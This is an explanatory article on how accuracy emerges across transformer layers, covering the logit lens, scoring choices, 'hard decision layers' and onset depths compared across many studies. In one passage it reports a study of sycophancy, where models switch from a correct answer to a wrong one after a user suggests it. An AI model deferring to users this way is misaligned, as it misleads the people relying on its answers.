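# When Task Accuracy Appears Across the Layers of a Transformer

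## What does it mean to measure a model's accuracy at one of its layers?

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It has a stack of layers, often several dozen, that each update the same internal vectors in turn. Normally, only the last layer's output is turned into a prediction. But researchers can also take the vector at any earlier layer, turn it into a prediction, and check it against the right answer. Layer-wise accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer decoded at a given layer is correct. On many tasks it stays close to guessing through the early layers and then climbs steeply, usually somewhere between the middle of the stack and about four fifths of the way up.

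The meaning of an accuracy score at a layer depends on how the experimenters read that layer's vector and how they score the result. Two groups can test the same model on the same questions and report that accuracy rises at different layers, only because they scored it differently.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the input. In the largest GPT-2, this vector is a list of 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP), which works on each position separately.

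Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, which at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. This produces a single score for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token with a higher logit always has a higher probability.

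For a question with a short answer, the relevant vector is the one at the last position of the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from there. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, for example, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) measured layer-wise accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their prompt lists the options, and its last line is "The correct option is:" followed by an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter.

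Many experiments also put demonstrations, which are worked examples with answers, in the prompt before the real question. Performing a task from such a prompt is called in-context learning. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit, without changing the model's weights. So the model has to learn anything it learns about the task from the demonstrations during the same pass through the layers that produces the answer.

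### The logit lens

Number the layers from 1 to $L$. Write $h_0$ for the embedding at the last position, $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds. (Through attention $F_\ell$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) Then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Apply this repeatedly up to the top of the stack and the final vector splits into what was there at layer $\ell$ and what came afterwards:

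$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The model's actual output is $\text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(h_L))$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding and Norm the final normalisation. Now set the whole sum to zero. This is how Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write down the logit lens:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(h_\ell)).$$

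The same formula describes a truncated model. Removing every layer after $\ell$ and connecting the stream directly to the final normalisation and the unembedding gives the normalisation $h_\ell$ as its input. Running all the layers but multiplying the later outputs by zero gives it the same input. So "logit-lens accuracy at layer 16" and "accuracy of the model cut off after layer 16" are the same quantity. Measuring it doesn't require building the shorter models, because no layer depends on anything above it, so one complete run yields every $h_\ell$ and with it the prediction of every truncated version.

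The equivalence holds for only one token. If a truncated model writes a longer answer, its first token becomes part of the input for the second, so its text can diverge from the full model's. The equivalence also doesn't cover removing a few layers from the middle of a model, because the last layers still run and receive a vector they normally wouldn't.

Decoding $h_\ell$ directly gives the same result as zeroing the later layers' outputs only if the residual stream is a plain running sum. Pre-norm transformers meet this condition because they normalise a copy of the vector on its way into each layer and leave the stream itself alone. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical of modern language models. The original transformer instead normalised the stream after each addition (post-norm). In a post-norm model, the later normalisations still act on the vector even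 when the later layers add nothing, so the two methods give different results. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, encountered this problem with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on a post-norm transformer. Their version of the lens sets the later outputs to zero and leaves the later normalisations in place.

Some recent language models depart from the sum in other ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream several times the usual width, which a mixing matrix multiplies at every layer:

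$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

If the later layers' outputs are set to zero here, the matrices $B$ still apply, so a remixed $X_\ell$ reaches the top. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, goes further and replaces ordinary residual connections with attention residuals, in which a layer attends over the outputs of earlier layers, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the input to each part of a layer as a mixture of earlier outputs, weighted by learned attention. Such a model has no single running total to decode, so anyone measuring its "accuracy at layer 30" must first specify which mixture they mean.

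The lens dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. Nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and decoding the middle layers gave readable guesses at the next token. Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense, later ones produced words of roughly the right kind, and layers after that produced something close to the final output. After "model with 175", for example, one of the early guesses was "million". The correct continuation was "billion", and the full model predicted a comma.

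nostalgebraist points out that the lens could fail on a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes. If each layer first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way, no information would be lost, but the lens would show gibberish. Training is unlikely to produce such a network, because a layer that adds to its input can easily learn to leave most of it alone, which tends to keep all the layers in the same coordinates. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over one big one.

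Those are reasons to expect sensible readouts, but they don't guarantee them. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that although the final vector is a sum, each later term depends non-linearly on the earlier ones. The architecture therefore doesn't ensure that a middle-layer readout accurately reflects what the model is about to output, and the lens has to be judged by its results. That seems right, and it suggests a modest reading of the formula, close to the wording in *What do your logits know?* (2026), in which $p_\ell$ is the prediction the model would make if nothing more were added to the residual stream. In a real run, the later layers add a great deal more.

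How much can the lens miss? Take two candidate answers, A and B, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be their rows in the unembedding. Leaving aside a constant that some models add, the difference between their logits at layer $\ell$ is

$$z_\ell(A) - z_\ell(B) = (w_A - w_B) \cdot \text{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The comparison therefore measures only one direction in a space that, for GPT-2, has 1,600 dimensions. If a middle layer holds the answer in some other direction and a later layer moves it into this one, lens accuracy will stay at chance until that later layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compare this with probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier on a layer's vectors. A probe can find the answer in any direction, but they consider that a low bar, especially for easy tasks and large vectors. High lens accuracy shows more, because the answer must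 lie along a direction that the model itself decodes from. It implies that a probe would succeed too, but a probe can also succeed when lens accuracy is low. The tuned lens, which applies a learned map to each layer's vectors before the unembedding, falls between the original lens and a probe.

Results from two papers may differ by one layer only because of how the papers number layers or where they read the stream. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1. Some also read the stream more than once per layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, decodes both before the attention part and before the feed-forward part.

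### Scoring the readout

The lens gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. We write $z_{i,\ell}(v)$ for the logit of token $v$ at layer $\ell$ on question $i$, $c_i$ for the correct token, and $N$ for the number of questions.

The strictest score is whole-vocabulary accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy. The correct token has to beat everything:

$$\text{Acc}^{\text{vocab}}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[c_i = \arg\max_{v \in V} z_{i,\ell}(v)\Big].$$

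Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is the vocabulary. Chance accuracy is practically zero, since a uniformly random guess succeeds once in 50,257 tries with GPT-2's vocabulary and less than once in 250,000 with BLOOM's, which Belrose and colleagues give as the largest in their set.

Constrained accuracy replaces $V$ with the set $S$ of permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D. The correct option has to outrank only the other options, so chance accuracy with $k$ options is $1/k$, or 25% for four. A layer that always ranks the same letter first will score the share of questions whose answer is that letter, which equals $1/k$ for every letter only if the answer key is balanced. A layer could therefore score 31% on a hundred four-option questions without holding any information about the answers.

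Constrained accuracy is never lower than whole-vocabulary accuracy, since a correct answer that ranks first in the whole vocabulary also ranks first among the options. The gap is the share of questions on which the correct answer ranks first among the options but some other token ranks first overall. Both scores also depend on one exact token per answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal checked that each of their labels was a single token, but they concede that a middle layer might rank "b" or "second" first when the key has "B", and their scoring would not count it.

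Calibrated accuracy corrects for a model's tendency to favor some labels regardless of the question. On MRPC, a dataset that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, Halawi and colleagues show a model giving "True" a higher probability than "False" for both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. A layer with this bias can carry information about the answer and still score 50%. With two labels, they therefore count a question as correct if the right label's probability exceeds that label's median over the dataset. With $k$ labels, the threshold is the $(k-1)/k$ quantile, so with four labels, the right label's probability must be in the top quarter of its values over the dataset. If a label's probability were unrelated to the question, it would exceed the threshold $1/k$ of the time, so chance accuracy is again $1/k$.

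The method takes its thresholds from the whole dataset, so it can't score a single question by itself. The score can reach 100% only if the labels are about equally common, a condition Halawi and colleagues met by balancing their data. With three or more labels, the method no longer picks a single answer, because a wrong label can clear its own threshold on the same question as the correct one. But calibration does make the curves steadier. Without it, Halawi and colleagues found early-layer accuracy much noisier and sometimes no different from the baseline.

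The remaining two measures are not accuracies, though authors often plot them beside accuracy. Average rank follows one answer's place in the ordering. In *The Hard Decision Layer* it is the option $\hat{y}_i$ that the model ends up choosing on question $i$, whether or not it is correct:

$$\overline{\text{rank}}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{rank}_{i,\ell}(\hat{y}_i).$$

If four options are ranked in random order, the model's final answer has an average rank of 2.5. At the last layer its rank is 1 by definition, even for a model that gets every question wrong. nostalgebraist's original post used a similar measure over the whole vocabulary, where the model's final top guess can start tens of thousands of places down the ranking.

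Decision margin asks by how much the correct option wins. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, define it as the correct option's logit minus the best wrong option's, averaged over questions:

$$\text{DM}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_{i,\ell}(c_i) - \max_{j \in S,\, j \neq c_i} z_{i,\ell}(j)\Big).$$

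Their introduction calls this margin a gap in probability, but the formula subtracts logits, which gives the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. On a single question, the margin is positive if the answer is right under constrained accuracy and negative if it is wrong. The mean margin, however, can be positive even when most answers are wrong. For example, one question with a margin of +10 and three with −1 give a mean of +1.75 and an accuracy of 25%.

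With more than two options, the average margin at chance is below zero, because the correct option's logit is compared with the highest of several others. If the four logits were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the average margin would be about −0.85 standard deviations. A negative average margin in the early layers is therefore what we would expect if those layers had no information about the answer, and doesn't show that they are biased toward wrong answers. So accuracy can rise above 25% some layers before the average margin crosses zero.

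### A worked example

Suppose a model with four layers is given a question with two permitted answers, A and B, and A is correct. At successive layers, the logit of A minus the logit of B is −0.4, −0.3, 1.2 and 2.0. An unrelated word, such as "the", has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary at layers 1 to 3, and A has the highest at layer 4.

| Layer | Logit of A minus logit of B | Probability of A, if only A and B count | Constrained answer | Whole-vocabulary answer |
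|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.40 | B (wrong) | "the" (wrong) |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.43 | B (wrong) | "the" (wrong) |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.77 | A (right) | "the" (wrong) |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.88 | A (right) | A (right) |

The model gets the question right from layer 3 on when measured by constrained accuracy, but only at layer 4 when measured by whole-vocabulary accuracy. A version of the model truncated to three layers would likewise print "the", even though it would score A higher than the other letter.

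Calibration can again change the layer at which accuracy appears. Suppose layer 2 favours B on every question in the dataset, with a median difference of −0.9. This question's difference of −0.3 is well above that median. If the experimenter compares probabilities over the two labels alone, calibrated accuracy therefore counts the question as correct at layer 2, although the plain constrained answer there is still B. Three ways of measuring accuracy have now given three different layers for the same four vectors, and none of them is wrong.

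The column of differences also shows that the model moved slightly towards A between layers 1 and 2. Neither right-or-wrong column shows this change, because accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1. An accuracy curve gets its shape from averaging over many questions, and it is steep when many of them flip between wrong and right at about the same depth.

### Identified, decodable, settled

People describing these curves often say the model "knows" or "decides" at some layer. These words can refer to at least three separate events.

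A model can identify the task without having the answer. Its internal vectors may carry the information that this is, say, a sentiment question with "Positive" and "Negative" as the possible replies. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones and found that performance barely dropped on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, across 12 models including GPT-3. They concluded that much of what demonstrations supply is the set of possible labels, the kind of input and the format. But correct labels sometimes matter. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost about 15 percentage points of calibrated accuracy when 40 demonstrations had random labels instead of correct ones.

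The lens can hint at this first event. Halawi and colleagues plot the total probability on the permitted labels separately from accuracy. In the worked example, A and B ranking second and third behind "the" at layer 2 would be such a hint. But a vector may encode the task in directions that the unembedding doesn't yet pick up. Testing for that requires an intervention such as activation patching, which *MicroLens* (2026) describes as replacing an internal vector with its value from another prompt and measuring the effect.

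Layer-wise accuracy measures another event, which is when the answer becomes decodable. Decodability always depends on a readout and a score, as the example shows, so "the answer is decodable at layer 20" is incomplete without both. The model also may not use an answer that is decodable. The lens displays information present in a vector, and *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, cautions that this can differ both from what the model uses internally and from what it will finally output.

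The output stops changing, or reaches saturation, at the earliest layer from which every readout through the last gives the same top answer. That answer doesn't have to be correct. In experiments by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, Qwen3-4B answered 100 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. At layer 25 of 36, the option it would finally choose already had an average rank of 1.05, so the choice was nearly settled, but the final choice was correct 41% of the time.

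An answer that can be decoded at a middle layer can also be lost by the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles, some of them immediate checkmates, whose solution ranks first in the readout at a middle layer of Leela's network but is not the network's final choice. They found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved under nearly the same selection rules. The proportion may not carry over to language models, but Halawi and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models given mislabelled demonstrations, with higher accuracy partway through the layers than at the end.

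Luck can inflate a count of such cases. Sandmann and colleagues plot both the share of puzzles solved at each layer and the share solved at that layer or any earlier one. Luck contributes little to the second figure in chess, because there are many legal moves and a solution often takes several. On four-option questions, luck would account for nearly all of it, since a readout that picked an option at random at each of ten layers would be right at least once 94% of the time.

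Settling also differs from the other two events because it can be confirmed only after later layers have run. A vector taken from layer 20 is enough to score the answer at that layer, but not to determine whether the answer will change later. A system that stops early to save computation therefore has to predict whether the answer will last.

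## At which layer does accuracy rise, and how sharply?

When small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, much of the rise in accuracy happens at a single layer, usually between just over half and four fifths of the way through the model. The fullest measurements are in *The Hard Decision Layer*, where Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal decoded every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 100 random questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining several facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the broad exam benchmark MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). If a question had more than four options, they kept the correct one and three others chosen at random. They measured accuracy at each layer with answers restricted to the four option letters, so chance is 25%.

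They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the model's final choice falls furthest from the layer before. (The paper's printed formula has its sign reversed, and taken literally would select the layer where the final choice loses the most ground.)

The table gives three accuracies in each cell: before the hard decision layer, at that layer, and at the last layer.

| Model | Hard decision layer | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
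|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24, 0.63, 0.80 | 0.28, 0.59, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.59 | 0.29, 0.41, 0.32 (at layer 23) |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45, 0.68, 0.76 | 0.38, 0.56, 0.62 | 0.30, 0.46, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26, 0.87, 0.86 | 0.31, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.23, 0.58, 0.61 | 0.24, 0.40, 0.41 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30, 0.56, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.51, 0.67 | 0.32, 0.45, 0.47 | 0.27, 0.36, 0.41 (at layer 33) |

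The most striking case is Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rises from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and changes by one point over the remaining 11 layers.

It is unclear what the "before" and "at" figures measure, because the paper prints the same QASC results under two different captions. Under one caption, they are averages over all the layers before the hard decision layer and over all the layers from it onward; under the other, they are accuracies at two neighbouring layers. The difference matters because averages could hide a gradual rise. The second caption seems more likely to be right. If Mistral's 45% on CommonsenseQA were an average over 19 layers, the model would be far above chance for much of the stack, but the text describes accuracy before the hard decision layer as hovering around 25%. The rest of this section treats the figures as accuracies at neighbouring layers.

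On that reading, we can compare how sharp the steps are by measuring what share of the rise from chance to final accuracy happens at this one layer. Leaving out SuperGPQA, where final accuracies are too low for the share to mean much, it is highest for Qwen, at 83% to 100%, compared with 59% to 71% for Llama, 55% to 59% for Granite and 45% to 67% for Mistral.

### Is it a decision, and is the layer fixed?

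The name "hard decision layer" suits Qwen better than the other models. At layer 25, the option Qwen finally picks has an average rank between 1.01 and 1.09 on all four datasets, so it nearly always ranks first already. At Llama's layer 18, the average rank on MMLU-Pro is still 1.97, compared with 2.5 for a random ordering. The reported standard deviation implies that Llama's final choice ranked first on at most about 53 of the 100 questions. Llama has started to separate the options at that layer, but it will still change its answer on about half the questions or more.

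The hard decision layer is defined as the layer where the average rank falls most, so every model has one, even if the rank falls gradually. Finding one in every model is therefore only weak evidence of a sharp change. The better evidence is that the fall is large and happens at the same layer on different datasets, which holds in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Both exceptions are on SuperGPQA, where Granite's layer moves from 32 to 33 and Llama's from 18 to 23. Llama's final accuracy there is only 32%, too close to guessing to tell apart reliably with 100 questions. But low accuracy doesn't fully explain the move, since the definition is based on the model's choice, whether or not that choice is right. Perhaps Llama's ranking improves in several steps of similar size on these questions, so a handful of questions could decide which step is the largest. The small sample makes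 other comparisons uncertain too. An accuracy of 50% measured on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Mistral's rise from 27% to 33% on SuperGPQA may be due to chance.

An independent study found nearly the same layers for two of the models. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B four-option science questions from MMLU and tracked the probability of the correct letter among the four. In Llama, the probability stays near 25% through layer 16 and then rises sharply. Chen and colleagues count layers from 0, so the rise starts at the eighteenth layer, where Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also put it. In Mistral, the rise starts at the nineteenth layer, one before the hard decision layer. That would explain why Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was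 already 45% just before that layer.

Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and then got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer. Their curves therefore have to end on the correct letter, so they can show where accuracy rises but not how high it gets.

### Fine-tuning, labels and the number of options

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal then changed the model and the question format to see whether the hard decision layer would move. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama separately for each dataset on 8,000 to 10,000 training questions, using LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Final accuracy mostly improved, for example from 61% to 69% for Qwen on MMLU-Pro. The hard decision layer stayed the same in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from layer 23 to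 layer 18, in line with Llama's other datasets.

The number of options didn't change the layer at which accuracy rose either. On QASC, that layer was 25 for Qwen and 18 for Llama with three, four or five options. Before that layer, accuracy followed chance, as expected. Qwen scored 32%, 31% and 22%, where guessing would give 33%, 25% and 20%.

Changing the labels from letters to Arabic or Roman numerals also didn't change the layer at which accuracy rose, but it did change the size of the rise. On QASC with letters, Qwen reached 70% at layer 25 and gained only 2 more points by the final layer. With Roman numerals, it reached 57% at layer 25 and 77% by the final layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that training data contain more questions labelled with letters and Arabic numerals than with Roman numerals. Just before layer 18, Llama was at 28% with letters but already at 42%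 or 43% with either kind of numeral, well above chance. The pattern of a flat line at 25% followed by a jump therefore depends partly on using letters as labels.

The fine-tuning result doesn't justify their conclusion that the layer is an intrinsic property of the architecture and not a product of training. One pass of LoRA over a few thousand questions is a light change to a model that has already learned to answer multiple-choice questions, so the test shows only that the layer survives light retraining. *Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) gives contrary evidence from the original training of three models, OLMo-2, OLMo-0724 and the Japanese-English model LLM-jp. It reports their logit-lens accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks at many checkpoints. All three have 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and about 7 billion parameters, but accuracy improved during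 training only from layer 22 upward in OLMo-2, from layer 28 in OLMo-0724 and from layer 20 in LLM-jp. The rise therefore develops during training, and the number of layers and their width don't determine where it occurs. Architecture may still contribute, because the models differ in details such as where they normalise.

### Do bigger models answer earlier?

Across the four models in *The Hard Decision Layer*, the decision layer comes earlier, relative to depth, in larger models. It is at 80% of the depth in the 2B model, 69% in the 4B, 63% in the 7B and 56% in the 8B. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal take this as a sign that models with more capacity select their answers in earlier layers.

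Four models are weak evidence for such a trend. Even if size had no effect, they would fall in this order one time in 24. They also come from four different developers, so differences in training data or design could explain the order.

Results on other models don't support a general rule linking model size to onset depth. The three models that Nakagi and colleagues studied are nearly the same size, yet their onsets range from 63% to 88% of the depth. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) defines onset as the layer at which internal vectors start to group by answer, and reports it at 63% of the depth in Llama-3.2-1B, 71% in the much larger Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in Llama-3.1-8B. Onset may still come earlier in larger models within a family, as it does in the two Llama models. Testing that properly would require models of several sizes from one developer, trained on the same data and scored in the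 same way.

### Next-word prediction climbs gradually

Ordinary text gives a very different curve. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) tests GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on predicting the next token of Wikipedia text. It reports whole-vocabulary accuracy over 204,800 tokens.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
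| 2 | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Accuracy rises faster in later layers, but no single layer stands out. Balogh distinguishes an early phase that gains 1 or 2 points per layer from a "decision" phase at layers 8 to 10 that gains 5 or 6 per layer. With the logit lens, each of the last five layers adds between 4.6 and 6.8 points, and the largest gain is 17% of the final accuracy. With the tuned lens, accuracy starts higher and rises even more evenly.

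GPT-2 Small is an old and very small model, so this comparison on its own can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal made a preliminary check that kept the model fixed. They had Qwen3-4B write solutions to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and decoded its layers as it produced the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th token. The token it wrote settled into first place around layer 25, as in the multiple-choice tests, but the change was less pronounced and the runner-up tokens showed no clear pattern. The check covered only a few positions, and it didn't measure accuracy because it tracked the model's own output.

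Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 70B with GSM8K text. They measured the overlap between each layer's top five tokens and those of the final output. The overlap starts to increase sharply around the middle of the network, and later layers keep refining the distribution, which they describe as incremental updates to the prediction. This comparison also measures agreement with the final output, which can rise while accuracy does not.

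### Why the two curves differ

Accuracy rises steeply only if many answers change from wrong to right at about the same depth. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the net gain at layer 25 is 61 questions out of 100, so most of the answers must become correct at that layer.

Accuracy on different multiple-choice questions could plausibly rise at the same layer because, whatever the subject, the model has to write one of four letters at the same point in the same prompt. The lens won't show the answer until the model has converted its preferred option into a letter, even if the model has already worked out the content. If that conversion happens at a particular layer, the answers to easy and hard questions will become readable there together. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal favour an explanation of this kind. They argue that stored knowledge would be unlikely to sit in the same layer for four different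 datasets, so the layer probably has to do with selecting among options.

In running text, the next token can depend on many kinds of information, and the correct token can reach first place at very different layers. Balogh gives three examples from GPT-2 Small. After "Abraham", the token "Lincoln" ranks first from the first layer. In a sentence about where astronauts landed, "Moon" overtakes "planet" only at the eleventh layer. "Second", as the unit in the speed of light, ranks first only at the twelfth and last layer. Accuracy averaged over thousands of such tokens therefore rises gradually across layers, even if each prediction changes abruptly.

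The scoring also differs, since an answer letter is compared with three alternatives and a GPT-2 token with more than 50,000. But accuracy can rise steeply even when a model is scored over a large vocabulary. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, scored Gemma-2-2B over its full vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, using five groups of similar prompts with one-token answers. The groups covered sequences to continue (such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"), sums, capitals, opposites and analogies. In all five, accuracy was zero through the first 16 of 26 layers and then rose sharply. On sequences, it passed 10% at the twentieth layer and had reached 60% at the twenty-first. This supports the idea that the curve is steep when the model starts answering the questions correctly at about the same layer.

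Billa's results show where accuracy rises more reliably than how high it gets. For capitals, the lens's accuracy peaks at 28% at the last layer, although the model answers 60% of those prompts correctly. The lens at the last layer should reproduce the model's output, so the two figures must come from different scoring methods or different vectors.

### Larger and newer models

Scoring answers against the full vocabulary can put the onset at a much later layer. The widest test of this is *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026), which covers 18 open-weight models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and OLMo 3.1. The models had to name figures from ten mythologies, such as the supreme sky god in Finnish mythology. The onset is the layer at which the first token of the correct name ranks first in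 the whole vocabulary for 5% of the figures. In every model it came in the last 12% of the layers, at a median depth of 96%. Neither model size nor a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token, made a clear difference.

Llama-3.1-8B is one of the 18 models, so its answers become readable at 56% of the depth when they are letters and at 88% or later when they are names of gods. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the questions and the definitions of onset also differ. On average, the models produced the right name for only 26% of the figures, and Llama-3.2-1B did so for 9%, so in some models accuracy can rise only a little across the layers. When Chelombitko and colleagues turned the task into a choice among ten names, average accuracy rose to 67%, but they measured this only at the final output. Measuring accuracy at each layer for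 both versions of the task would show how much of the delay comes from the answer format.

The largest model that any of these studies tested on letter answers has 9 billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's internal vectors, so it can't be used on closed models.

### Onset layers compared

Shi and colleagues place the transition at the layer where the average decision margin turns positive. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 30, five layers above the model's hard decision layer. According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), answers about family relations become decodable around two thirds of the way through the layers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), models count repeated words. A digit becomes their top prediction only after three quarters of the depth or more, and in some models it is the wrong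 digit.

Layer numbers in the table start at 1, and those from studies that count from 0 have been converted. GPT-2 Small has no jump in accuracy, so the table gives the layer at which its accuracy passes half the final value.

| Study | Task | What marks the onset | Model and layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rana | Short factual answers | Grouping of vectors by answer gets halfway from chance to its peak | Llama-3.1-8B, 15 of 32 | 47% |
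| | | | Gemma-2-9B, 26 of 42 | 62% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B, 10 of 16 | 63% |
| | | | Qwen2.5-7B, 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Csordás and colleagues | Mathematical text | Top five tokens start to match the final output | Llama 3.1 70B | about 50% |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Four-option questions | Largest fall in the average rank of the final choice | Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of 32 | 56% |
| | | | Mistral-7B, 20 of 32 | 63% |
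| | | | Qwen3-4B, 25 of 36 | 69% |
| | | | Granite-3.3-2B, 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four-option science questions | Probability of the correct letter starts to rise sharply | Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of 32 | 56% |
| | | | Mistral-7B, 19 of 32 | 59% |
| | | | Gemma-2-9B, 29 of 42 | 69% |
| Shi and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Average decision margin turns positive | Llama3-8B, 18 of 32 | 56% |
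| | | | Llama2-7B, 19 of 32 | 59% |
| | | | Qwen3-4B, 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Nakagi and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Lowest layer where accuracy improves during training | LLM-jp, 20 of 32 | 63% |
| | | | OLMo-2, 22 of 32 | 69% |
| | | | OLMo-0724, 28 of 32 | 88% |
| *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* | Family relations | Answer becomes decodable | Models up to 14B | about 67% |
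| Balogh | Next token of Wikipedia text | Half of final accuracy | GPT-2 Small, 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Billa | Continuing a sequence | 10% accuracy over the whole vocabulary | Gemma-2-2B, 20 of 26 | 77% |
| *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* | Counting repeated words | A digit becomes the top prediction | Qwen2.5-3B | 75% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B, 13 of 16 | 81% |
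| | | | Qwen2.5-7B | 88% |
| Chelombitko and colleagues | Naming mythological figures | 5% accuracy over the whole vocabulary | 18 models, 1.2B to 34B | 88% to 97% |

"Middle layers" can therefore mean anything from just under half to over four fifths of a model's depth, and open-ended names appear later still. The phrase is most precise for a single model on a single kind of question. For Llama-3.1-8B with lettered options, two groups found the same layer using different questions and definitions. But for Qwen3-4B, also on multiple-choice questions, two definitions give layers 25 and 30, a gap of 14% of the model's depth. The definitions may not account for the whole gap, because the two Qwen3-4B results come from different datasets and possibly different releases of the model. However, the average margin can stay negative after accuracy has risen above chance, so a definition based on the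 margin could give a later layer even on identical data.

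## Could the sharp rise come from the way the layers are read?

The way the layers are read explains part of the sharp rise. The choice of readout can move the rise by several layers, and scoring only the top answer makes it look more abrupt than the underlying change. On multiple-choice and short factual questions, a steep rise remains when researchers replace the logit lens with other readouts. But on ordinary text, a rise that looks late and steep through the logit lens becomes a slow climb through a trained lens.

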